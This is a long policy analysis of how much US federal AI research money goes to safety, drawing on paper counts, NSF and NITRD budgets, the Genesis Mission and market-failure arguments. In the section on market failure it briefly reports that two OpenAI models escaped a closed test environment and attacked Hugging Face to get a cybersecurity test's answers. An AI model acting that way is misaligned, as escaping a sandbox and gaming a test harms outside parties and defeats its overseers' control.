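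Analysts count papers because papers are easier to sort than budgets. One line in a budget table can cover hundreds of projects, but a paper usually includes a title, an abstract and the authors' employers, and sometimes lists its funders. Software can also sort every paper in a database, which avoids the sampling error that comes from reading only a few hundred grant abstracts.

### How the Observatory identifies safety papers

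ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes robustness, explainability, alignment with human intentions, unwanted bias, and the monitoring and testing of deployed systems. It leaves out most privacy research, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, and the use of AI to detect network intruders.

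ETO's rules classify the three invented grants from earlier the same way the middle definition does. The fog project counts if it studies robustness, and the hospital and intrusion projects do not count. But ETO also counts research on bias, so its definition falls between the middle and broad ones.

To apply the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. They used these labels to build a classifier, which they ran on the English-language AI articles in a database of over 280 million scholarly works. According to ETO's *Documentation*, two people who labeled the same 256 articles agreed on 75 percent of them. If each marked about three in ten as safety research, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.40.

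In tests, staff agreed with 73.1 percent of the classifier's safety labels, and the classifier found 79.8 percent of all the safety articles. If it did equally well on all AI papers, the articles it wrongly labeled as safety research would nearly offset the ones it missed, and a measured share of 5 percent would mean a true share of 4.6 percent.

The classifier may do worse on AI research generally than it did in its test, because safety papers were much more common in the test. Judging by the published scores, they made up about three in ten of the test articles. If 3 percent of US AI papers were about safety, and the classifier found 79.8 percent of them but also wrongly labeled 2.7 percent of the others as safety papers, it would report a safety share of 5 percent.

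### From the first count to the latest

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of AI research worldwide. Safety research grew 315 percent over the period, while AI research as a whole grew 121 percent. American authors contributed to 40 percent of the safety articles, European authors to 19 percent and Chinese authors to 12 percent.

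The best-known US figure appeared in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, a news report on the same analysis. Of 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, 5 percent (roughly 8,600) were about safety, compared with 1 percent for China. ETO's own post does not give these national shares, but its other numbers support them. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, 18 percent of them with American authors. Together with the safety counts, this implies a US safety share of 5.6 percent. The same calculation gives 1.2 percent for China.

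Many of these early safety papers were about adversarial examples, such as photos that someone has altered slightly to fool an image classifier. In a narrower study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by their citations. They found eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in total, on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (training a system to work out what people want). The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples.

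ETO has since updated its counts twice. *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still about 2 percent of AI research. The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. The table shows the safety articles counted in ETO's *AI safety* as a share of ETO's matching totals for all AI research.

| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share | Growth in safety articles |
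|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 137% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% |

The worldwide share in this edition works out to about 3 percent.

In the latest edition, US safety articles grew 66 percent and US AI articles overall grew 35 percent, so the safety share rose by nearly a quarter. The first edition put the US share at 5 percent and the latest puts it at 4.5 percent, but that doesn't mean the share fell. The editions are hard to compare because ETO has changed its data sources and the way it matches authors to organizations. For example, the first edition's percentages imply about 12,000 US safety articles for 2017 to 2022, slightly more than the latest edition lists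 for a later period, even though output was growing.

A newer count shows much faster growth at leading machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 through 2026. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety research. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The papers come from all countries, so the count does not directly measure US research, but it suggests that ETO's averages are well below the current level of interest among machine-learning researchers.

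### Converting papers to dollars

The safety share of federal money equals the safety share of papers only if the average safety paper has as much federal money behind it as the average paper on other AI topics. If s is the safety share of papers and r is the ratio between those two amounts, the safety share of dollars is:

s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

The value of r depends on how often each kind of paper has federal funding and how much federal money goes into each paper that has it.

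Suppose US researchers publish 10,000 AI papers, 500 of them about safety, and federal agencies fund a fifth of each kind. That makes 100 federally funded safety papers and 1,900 others. If the others cost the government $100,000 each, the result depends on the cost of a safety paper:

| Cost per safety paper | Safety spending | Other AI spending | Safety share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $59,000 | $5.9 million | $190 million | 3% |
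| $100,000 | $10 million | $190 million | 5% |
| $165,000 | $16.5 million | $190 million | 8% |

Differences in how often papers receive federal funding have the same effect. If every paper cost $100,000 but agencies funded only 12 percent of safety papers and 20 percent of other papers, safety would again receive about 3 percent of the money.

The invented figure of $100,000 per paper is realistic for NSF. US authors published about 43,600 AI papers a year, according to ETO's latest edition. If NSF supported 12 percent of them, as in an older study of AI funding, its $635.65 million for AI in 2024 would come to about $120,000 per paper.

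Costs vary widely within safety research. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee put the cost of computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper", which presumably leaves out salaries. Another lost a major grant and had to abandon an estimated $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Two people's estimates can't supply an average, but they show that r depends heavily on the mix of projects. A field that mostly runs computer experiments will produce far more papers per dollar than one that mostly studies people.

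Safety's share of funding also depends on the cost of other AI research. Papers on AI in medicine make up roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. If studies with patients and clinical data cost more than most safety papers, safety's share of dollars will be lower than its share of papers.

Some federal money goes to work that produces few papers or none, such as computing centers, student fellowships, classified projects and CAISI's tests of commercial models. An analyst has to decide whether to spread this money over the papers that appear or leave it out of the calculation.

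### Which papers had federal money

Analysts usually identify a paper's funders from the acknowledgments section, where authors thank them. Databases extract the names, and analysts match the different spellings of each agency. The record is incomplete because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and databases miss some names.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined papers from ten leading AI conferences. From 2018 to 2022, 61 percent named a funder, and 51 percent had public or nonprofit funding but no company funding. In the machine-learning conferences, 53 percent of papers named no funder. They treat their figures as lower bounds. Their public and nonprofit group includes foreign governments, and the three funders that appeared most often in their wider citation data were all European.

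*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest published link between safety research and named federal agencies. The study sorted papers into clusters by citation, identified 600 large clusters on AI, and searched the acknowledgments for six public funders, including NSF and NIH. About 12 percent of the US papers acknowledged NSF and about 8 percent acknowledged NIH. DARPA and the Department of Energy were not among the six, so the total for all federal agencies is probably higher than these two figures suggest.

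Three of the fast-growing clusters they describe cover safety or trustworthiness topics: interpretable machine learning, fairness, and adversarial attacks on neural networks. In all three, NSF and NIH each supported a larger share of the papers than their median across the 600 clusters, which was 1.7 percent for NSF and 0.4 percent for NIH. This is a low bar, because those medians are small and each agency by definition exceeds its own in about half of the clusters. NSF was also the leading contributor among the six funders to the interpretability and fairness clusters. The results show that both agencies paid for such research, but not how many papers they supported or what those papers cost.

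ETO has used funder data to study another field. *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, by Batalis, covers 15 fast-growing clusters that combine AI with biology. Only about a third of the papers had any funder data, but NIH and NSF had supported thousands of them.

An analyst could do the same for safety. ETO publishes safety labels that work with OpenAlex, a large open database of research, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the dataset. The analyst could match the labeled papers to their funders and compare how often NSF, NIH and DARPA appear on safety papers and on other AI papers. This would give the first part of r, as long as authors in both groups are equally careful about naming their funders.

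The analyst would also need a rule for shared funding. If a paper lists NSF, NIH and Google as funders, counting it once for each will exaggerate the federal role, while crediting each with a third of the paper assumes they paid equally.

### The delay from award to paper

Papers reflect funding decisions that agencies made years earlier. A three-year grant from 2023 may produce its first paper in 2024 and its last in 2027 or 2028. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program made its first awards in 2023, so none of its research can be among the 172,621 papers in the widely quoted US figure.

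When safety's share of funding is growing, its share of papers underestimates its share of current awards, because papers appear years after the grants that funded them. Suppose the safety share of new grants rises steadily from 4 to 8 percent over four years, and papers appear three years after the award on average. In the final year, safety would receive 8 percent of new money but account for only 5 percent of papers. After a cut, the share of papers would be an overestimate for several years, while papers from older grants were still appearing. ETO adds to the delay because its data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete.

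### Paper counts and federal priorities

In ETO's country table, the share of AI papers that concern safety is three times as high for the US as for China. This difference is better evidence about researchers than about how much each government cares about AI safety. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that China's main science foundation was credited as a funder on about 70 percent of Chinese AI papers, compared with 12 percent for NSF on US papers. China's low share therefore reflects its government's funding choices more directly than the US share does. ETO's counts also leave out articles published only in Chinese.

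Company research also affects the US count. The six American companies in ETO's top ten for safety published up to 1,331 safety papers, equal to about 11 percent of the US total. Without these companies' papers, the US safety share would be about 4.3 percent instead of 4.5. Semafor reports that big technology companies have been publishing less since ChatGPT appeared. If they cut back on safety papers in particular, the US share could fall without any change in federal grants.

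Paper counts are more useful for judging whether a dollar estimate is plausible. CAISI and the three dedicated NSF programs received about 0.5 percent of federal AI research money in 2025. If that were all the federal money for safety research, and 4.5 percent of US AI papers were about safety, the average safety paper would have received about a tenth as much federal money as other AI papers. A gap that large is possible but unlikely, given NSF's presence in the interpretability and fairness clusters. General grants probably pay for much of the research, as the 10 to 15 percent estimate from NSF grant abstracts also suggests. But for safety to receive 15 percent of all federal AI money, the average safety paper would need nearly four times as much federal funding as other AI papers.

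## How safety funding compares with funding for capabilities and applications

A hypothetical $100 million of safety research would be 5.5 percent of the AI category in the President's request for fiscal 2026, but only 2.4 percent of all federal AI research in fiscal 2025. The same research can therefore look more than twice as large, depending on which total it is compared with. Much of the remaining money goes to using AI in medicine and other sciences, as does most of the funding for the Genesis Mission, the government's $5 billion effort to speed up research with AI.

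### The same $100 million against different totals

The totals in this table come from NITRD.

| Denominator | Millions of dollars | Share for $100 million of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| AI category, 2026 requested | 1,834.0 | 5.5% |
| All AI research, 2026 requested | 2,822.8 | 3.5% |
| All AI research, 2024 actual | 3,911.3 | 2.6% |
| All AI research, 2025 estimated | 4,191.3 | 2.4% |
| All computing research, 2025 estimated | 11,631.1 | 0.9% |

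A rising safety share is evidence of growing support for safety only if safety funding also rises. The 2026 request, for example, would have cut federal AI research funding by a third. If Congress had agreed and agencies had kept safety funding at $100 million, the safety share would have risen from 2.4 to 3.5 percent. Agencies could also have cut safety funding to $67 million and kept the share at 2.4 percent.

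More than a third of the proposed cut, $517 million out of $1,369 million, was at NIH. The safety share would therefore have risen partly because the government spent less on medical research that uses AI.

Congress rejected the request, so the actual 2026 total is probably close to the 2025 total. NSF's appropriation fell by 3.4 percent between the two years, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. The Department of Energy's Office of Science was due for a 1.9 percent increase under the 2026 spending bill, according to a summary by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). If the change in total federal AI research funding was between these two figures, $100 million would be 2.3 to 2.5 percent of the total. Dividing actual 2026 safety spending by the requested total would overstate the share by nearly half.

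### Separating capabilities from applications

A large part of federal AI research funding outside safety goes to applications, so counting all of it as capability funding overstates the ratio of capability to safety funding. For fiscal 2024, using the hypothetical figure of $100 million for safety research, that method would give $38 of capability research for every dollar of safety research.

The main reason is NIH, which supplied $979.8 million of the $1,674.3 million AI crosscut in fiscal 2024, mostly for AI used in or related to biomedical research. More than half of NIH's amount, $535.2 million, was for managing and analyzing large data sets. A project that uses an existing model to find patterns in patients' genes would fit in this category but do little to make AI itself more capable.

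NITRD's description of the crosscut as the part of other programs that "directly supports or advances AI capabilities" suggests otherwise, but it is weak evidence about what the money buys. The phrase covers everything in the crosscut, from robotics to teacher training, and NIH seems to calculate its AI figures with fixed ratios instead of examining each project.

The tables list agencies and subjects rather than purposes, so any split between capabilities and applications is rough. One approach is to group agencies by how closely their work is tied to a particular field:

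| Agencies | AI research in 2024, millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 | 32% |
| Other agencies with a specific field, such as agriculture, veterans' health or weather | 491 | 13% |
| NSF, the defense department with DARPA, the Department of Energy and NIST | 2,150 | 55% |

If all the safety research were in the last group, that group would include about $20 of other AI research for every dollar of safety research. This ratio probably overstates capability research, because some of the other money goes to applications. NSF, for example, supports institutes that use AI for weather forecasting, and the Department of Energy uses AI in physics and chemistry. If half of the group's other money went to applications, equipment and training, the ratio of capability research to safety research would be about ten to one.

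The grouping is also wrong in the other direction. A medical researcher who needs a better way to analyze scans may invent a method that improves vision models generally. The Food and Drug Administration, which has $86.3 million in the second group, regulates medical devices that contain AI, so some of its money may belong in the safety numerator.

Which ratio to use depends on the question. Application research belongs in the denominator when measuring the share of the AI research budget that goes to safety, but not when assessing whether the government is advancing AI faster than it is learning to control it.

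### A scenario for NSF

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that 10 to 15 percent of AI grant money in NSF's computing directorate went to trustworthy AI. NSF had $550 million in the AI category in fiscal 2024. Applying that rate to the $550 million gives $55 million to $82.5 million from NSF alone, or 1.4 to 2.1 percent of all federal AI research funding.

This is a scenario, and several of its assumptions could fail.

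This estimate assumes that the rest of NSF funds trustworthy AI at the same rate as the computing directorate. Biologists and geologists with AI grants are more likely to apply the technology, so the rate elsewhere could be much lower. The computing directorate had about 54 percent of NSF's AI money in 2024, by the agency's count. The low case in the table below assumes that the other directorates funded no trustworthy AI.

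It also assumes that a rate from fiscal 2018 to 2022 still applied in 2024. The rate may have risen, because NSF started two of its three dedicated programs after that period. It could also have fallen, if demand for grants on language models and their uses grew faster.

The rate itself is uncertain. With sampling error alone, it could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 17 percent.

The scenario also uses the broad definition. Under the middle one, the rate would be about 8 percent.

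Another assumption is that NSF's AI category resembles the grants the Federation sampled. The Federation found grants by searching for terms such as "machine learning", which would also have picked up projects that NSF reports under robotics or cybersecurity. Leaving out NSF's $274.9 million in the crosscut may therefore make the result too low. The $550 million also includes $30.8 million in supplemental funds, which may have paid for a different mix of work.

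| Version of the scenario | Trustworthy AI, millions of dollars | Share of all federal AI research |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 55–82.5 | 1.4–2.1% |
| Only the computing directorate funds it | 30–44 | 0.8–1.1% |
| Rate of 7 to 17 percent | 38.5–93.5 | 1.0–2.4% |
| Middle definition, rate of 8 percent | 44 | 1.1% |
| Crosscut included | 82–124 | 2.1–3.2% |

If the rate had risen by half since 2022, the result would match the last row, because the crosscut also increases the amount of money by half.

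The scenario leaves out spending by other agencies, so it can't be used to estimate the federal share. For that share to reach 5 percent in 2024, total funding for safety and trustworthiness research would have had to be about $196 million. The other agencies would have needed to spend $113 million to $141 million of that, or around 4 percent of their AI money. That isn't implausible, given DARPA's programs, but no published count shows it.

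### What the Genesis Mission pays for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy is building the mission's shared platform to connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI models and scientific data.

In July 2026, the government announced that more than 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion in research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Some of that total may therefore be the value of data or equipment the agencies already have, rather than money for researchers.

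The announcement lists 18 scientific challenges, including finding the causes of chronic disease, planning the electricity grid, searching old space telescope data and speeding up the design of nuclear weapon components. Most of this is application research, but a few challenges could also advance AI itself. One aims to develop more efficient chips, partly for AI computing, and another to develop laboratories where AI systems run experiments on their own. The Department of Energy is also paying for new scientific AI models. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

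The awards announced so far total much less than $5 billion. In July, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects to share roughly $300 million. The largest will receive $60 million over three years to help build nuclear facilities faster and run them at lower cost, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department can still cancel an award during negotiations.

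Twelve more awards, worth $159 million, followed in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes projects that apply AI to science, including work on fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy and enzyme design.

### The period and the new money

The White House gave no period for the $5 billion. The most detailed breakdown is in AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), which reports what officials said at a Genesis summit:

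| Agency | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | over $250 million | Not stated; for research awards |
| Defense department | over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Defense department | over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 |
| NASA | over $100 million | The next few years |

If all of these amounts are part of the $5 billion, they make up about $1.85 billion of it. The remaining $3 billion or so has no public breakdown. Most of the identified money is for defense in fiscal 2027, and Congress had not yet appropriated that money when officials announced it. Companies and other partners promised another $800 million, which may include free services. Google's contribution, for example, is $40 million in AI use and cloud credits.

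The headline figure of $5 billion is larger than the entire federal AI research budget for fiscal 2025, but it is a commitment over several years. It would average about $1.7 billion a year over three years, or $1 billion a year over five.

Much of the money probably isn't new. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee that it will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. He also told the committee that total federal science funding is due to fall in 2027. NSF's statement on the mission refers to its "longstanding investments" in AI research and computing, and NASA says it is exploring how its missions, data and expertise can help. Both statements fit relabeled existing work at least as well as new spending.

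The Department of Energy's budget leaves little room for growth either. The President requested $8.38 billion for 2027 for all the programs under the department's science chief, Darío Gil, who also directs the Genesis Mission. That is only $116 million more than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The request would also cut some environmental modeling by 76 percent and focus the remaining work on AI and the Genesis Mission, AIP reports.

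Gil disputes reports that the department is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has also spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both can be true if the awards use money that the department would have spent on AI for science anyway, in which case little of its contribution is new.

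The clearest new money came from a July 2025 budget law that predates the Genesis mission. The law gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and gave its nuclear weapons agency $115 million for national security work with AI. The House committee's briefing paper lists both amounts as background to Genesis. Together they would be about 5 percent of the $5 billion, but no public document shows whether the $5 billion includes them.

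Genesis's effect on the safety share depends on where its money comes from. If it added $1 billion a year of new AI research to the 2025 total, $100 million of safety research would fall from 2.4 to 1.9 percent of the total. If agencies only relabeled existing AI grants, the share would stay the same. A chemistry program that adds AI to qualify for Genesis may start to appear in the AI tables, which would lower the safety share even if the budgets for that program and for safety research hadn't changed.

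Safety funding could also fall. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argues that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. NSF's general grants probably pay for much more trustworthy AI research than its dedicated programs do. If NSF made fewer of those grants to pay for its part in Genesis, it would unintentionally cut some safety research.

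### Safety research within Genesis

None of the 18 challenges is about AI safety or assurance, and no agency has announced a separate amount for either.

Some of the work sounds closer to AI safety than it is. The $60 million nuclear project is meant to make nuclear facilities "safer", not AI. One challenge uses AI to detect biological threats, which is application research. NIST's contribution applies AI to manufacturing and cybersecurity, so it largely concerns using AI for security rather than making AI itself secure.

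A few Genesis projects may include assurance research. Scientists who let an AI system design an experiment need to know when its predictions are unreliable, and a team that developed a general method for checking them would meet the middle definition. The announcements don't give amounts for this kind of work, so an estimator would have to read and judge each project description. Genesis appears to have no dedicated safety funding, but the total share that goes to safety is unknown.

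The nuclear project alone averages $20 million a year. That is twice CAISI's budget and more than a generous estimate of the yearly awards from AI Forge, the program on interpretability, control and robustness. The difference is some indication of federal priorities, but it doesn't show that the government spends more on AI capabilities than on safety, because the nuclear project is an application of AI.

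### Reconciling the estimates

The Federation's 10 to 15 percent of NSF's AI category and the scenario's 1.4 to 2.1 percent of all federal AI research can describe the same grants. NSF's AI category was 14 percent of federal AI research in 2024, so a tenth of the category is 1.4 percent of the total.

The three dedicated NSF programs provided $8.4 million in 2024, about an eighth of the middle of the scenario's range. Their total is lower because it leaves out trustworthy AI research funded through ordinary grants, which the scenario is meant to include. Adding the two figures would count the dedicated programs twice.

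The shares based on papers are higher than every estimate below that uses all federal AI research as its denominator, but they don't measure dollars.

| Estimate | Numerator | Denominator | Years | Share | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation, dedicated NSF programs | About $20 million a year | Nearly $800 million a year for AI at NSF | No single year | 2.5% | Probably too high: seems to combine programs from different years and include private money |
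| Tally of three NSF programs | $8.4 million | $635.65 million for AI at NSF | 2024 | 1.3% | Too low: omits ordinary grants |
| Federation, sample of grants | Money for grants mainly about trustworthy AI | AI grant money in the computing directorate | 2018–2022 | 10–15% | Too high for NSF as a whole if other directorates fund less; small samples |
| Three NSF programs and CAISI | About $19 million | $4,191 million for all federal AI research | 2025 | 0.5% | Too low: omits DARPA, IARPA and ordinary grants |
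| Three NSF programs and all NIST AI work | About $60 million | $4,191 million for all federal AI research | 2025 | 1.4% | Mixed: includes other NIST research but omits most agencies |
| NSF scenario | $55–82.5 million | $3,911 million for all federal AI research | 2024, with a rate from 2018–2022 | 1.4–2.1% | Too low for the government as a whole: omits other agencies; may be too high for NSF |
| ETO, older count of US papers | About 8,600 safety papers | 172,621 AI papers | 2017–2021 | 5% | Measures papers, not dollars; includes research without federal funding |
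| ETO, latest count of US papers | 11,829 safety papers | 261,681 AI papers | 2019–2024 | 4.5% | Same as above; recent years may be incomplete |

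## Arguments over whether the share is too small

Advocates of more federal money for AI safety research argue that companies spend too little on knowledge that benefits everyone. The amounts under discussion range from $2 million a year for research prizes to a $10 billion national investment that RAND, a research organization, has analyzed. The prize bill was still in committee in September 2026. The proposals in Congress include one clear requirement to report a safety budget, which would cover only CAISI.

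The estimated shares, such as 0.5 percent for a few dedicated programs or 10 to 15 percent for one NSF directorate, don't show whether funding is too low. That depends on how much money the field can use well and whether important problems go unstudied at the current level of funding.

### The market-failure argument

The argument has three premises: safety knowledge is useful to everyone, companies therefore underinvest in it, and federal research can fill the gap.

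*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that assurance research is a "collective good" that the market won't supply fast enough. Suppose a method for detecting hidden goals in AI models would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of ten companies. The companies would gain $200 million in total, but no company would recover the cost if it paid for the method alone. If one company did pay and published the method, the other nine could use it for free.

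The group says market pressure, rivalries between executives, uncertain returns and geopolitics all push companies to build more advanced models first. Accidents can also harm people outside the company responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and wasn't running the test.

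A bad enough AI accident could hurt the whole industry. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, told the House Science Committee in 2023 that such an accident could end the United States' lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little to prevent one.

Kraprayoon (2025) makes a narrower case in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists. Companies do fix failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as bad customer-service chatbots and crashing cars. But Kraprayoon expects them to neglect basic research on why models develop unexpected abilities, because it brings little immediate revenue. Protecting AI infrastructure from foreign governments may take years of work that companies fail to coordinate.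 When interactions among many AI agents cause damage, it may be unclear who is liable.

The narrower argument is more convincing, but it supports funding particular topics, not everything that counts as safety research. Carmakers, for example, already have good reasons to make vision systems work in fog.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also wants federal money to go where commercial incentives are weak, including to research that companies have no commercial reason to publish (*Securing America's AI Future*, 2025). Unpublished safety research helps only the company that did it. CNAS puts private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024, about 28 times federal AI research funding that year. The private figure covers much more than research, so the ratio is weak evidence about safety research in particular.

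The third premise, that federal research can fill the gap, has less direct evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to the Human Genome Project and to NIH funding that increased biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. In both cases, companies could turn public results into products. Many safety results have no obvious product. Companies are therefore less likely to pay for safety research, but public funding for it may attract less private investment than it did in biology.

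The group also stresses how hard the research is. Interpretability methods explain only parts of a model's behavior, and no defense reliably withstands attacks. This difficulty helps explain why companies underinvest, but is also a reason to expect less from each additional federal dollar.

Outside researchers also need access to the companies' best models. Kraprayoon proposed a consortium, led by DARPA and NSF, in which companies would provide models and computing credits and keep full commercial rights to the results. A year later, the two agencies announced AI Forge, which has similar aims.

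Part of the case for public money rests on the government's own use of AI in weapons and intelligence. CNAS (2026), a paper on AI in national security, describes two failures of the Patriot missile system. In 1991, a software timing error let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Such incidents led to decades of investment in testing. An agency that buys AI for similar purposes has reason to fund research on its reliability, even if companies spend heavily on such research.

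### Proposed amounts

The market-failure argument doesn't lead to a specific funding amount, and the amounts people have suggested vary widely. The table compares them with the $4,191 million that federal agencies had for AI research in fiscal 2025.

| Proposal | Millions of dollars a year | Relative to federal AI research in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes in the Reliable AI Research Act | 2 | 0.05% |
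| Kraprayoon's fellowship program, including its grants | 40 | 1.0% |
| Kraprayoon's shift of existing funds | 210–420 | 5–10% |
| New Lines Institute's research program | 300 | 7.2% |
| RAND's $10 billion, if spread over ten years | 1,000 | 24% |
| RAND's $10 billion, if spread over five years | 2,000 | 48% |

Spent in a single year, RAND's $10 billion would be 2.4 times the whole federal AI research budget.

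Kraprayoon's 5 to 10 percent is the share of existing AI research money that agencies could move to assurance and security without new funding from Congress, not a calculation of the ideal share. The figure also covers protecting AI hardware and preventing model theft, which go beyond most of the research in the middle definition.

New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, wants $1.5 billion over five years for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules and which DARPA is also exploring. It argues that the most versatile kinds of machine learning aren't becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. The proposal would commit a large sum to one technical approach. Some of the money would probably fund new kinds of AI systems, which is capability research unless the main aim is reliability.

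### RAND's break-even analysis

In a March 2026 study, RAND examined whether a $10 billion national investment in AI trustworthiness research could be worth its cost. The public discussion site Society Speaks (2026) describes the study as a break-even analysis covering a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

A break-even analysis works backward from the price. It doesn't predict how well an investment will do, only how well it would have to do to pay for itself. If research costs C and the expected losses without it are L, the research breaks even when it removes this fraction of the losses:

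C / L

Expected losses are the damage from each possible event multiplied by that event's probability, added up over all the events. For example, a 10 percent chance of $10 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $1 trillion. Research costing $10 billion would pay for itself if it removed 1 percent of that loss. These figures and the ones below are illustrations, not RAND's results.

| Expected losses | Reduction needed to recover $10 billion |
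|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% |

The required reduction is larger if the research might fail. With a one-in-four chance of success, a successful program would have to remove 4 percent of a $1 trillion loss instead of 1 percent. If companies would have made half of the discoveries anyway, the program's results would have to remove 2 percent for the government's contribution to reach 1 percent. If the savings came 15 years after the spending, a discount rate of 3 percent a year would raise the threshold from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

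The threshold would be lower if the research also brought other benefits, such as faster adoption of AI in hospitals that don't trust it.

The size of the expected losses is very uncertain. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), cites earlier scenarios of AI accidents based on cyberattacks, industrial accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more, well short of a national catastrophe. It would take a thousand $1 billion accidents to reach $1 trillion, so an estimate that high depends on accidents becoming very common or on some chance of a much larger disaster.

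The calculation can also include deaths. Klement's *Preventing the terminator scenario* describes a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that starts from the value US policymakers place on a statistical life, about $10 million. Reducing one person's risk of death by one percentage point is therefore worth $100,000, and doing so for about 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. An investment of $10 billion would break even if it prevented 1,000 expected deaths, or about three per million people.

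That test looks easy to pass, but only if research reduces the risk. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, whatever safety devices they have. If that is right, research can remove only part of the expected losses. Jackson emphasizes how people deploy AI and prepare for failures more than how companies develop models, so some of the money might do more good spent on backup systems and emergency planning.

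Breaking even overall also doesn't show that the whole amount is worth spending. Suppose the first $2 billion of research prevents $9 billion in losses and the next $8 billion prevents only $3 billion more. The full program more than breaks even, with $12 billion in benefits for $10 billion, but the last $8 billion costs $5 billion more than it saves.

### Research that companies already fund

Companies have commercial reasons to make AI reliable. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) warns that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares away customers. Companies also do some safety research, and counts of safety papers may understate how much because companies don't publish everything.

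Kraprayoon replies that customers and lawsuits mainly draw attention to visible, immediate problems. That is a good argument for funding the neglected topics, but a poor one for paying universities to repeat work that companies would do and publish anyway. An agency could avoid some duplication by asking applicants why no company would fund their project.

Regulation is another possible remedy for market failure. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that companies' voluntary commitments are only a start and that safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight. Such rules could make companies pay for more safety work themselves. But regulators can't enforce a standard without a way to test whether companies meet it, and developing those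 tests may require public research.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Safety findings can help companies build more capable systems. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Ren and colleagues found that some common alignment benchmarks largely track general capability, so other safety research is likely to have the same problem.

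Research that makes AI more reliable can also speed up its adoption, which many supporters consider a benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants assurance research partly to allow "the widespread adoption of high-risk AI applications". Kraprayoon notes that only 32 percent of Americans trust AI and expects this low trust to slow adoption. But if research halves an AI system's failure rate and people then use the system three times as often, the number of failures rises by 50 percent.

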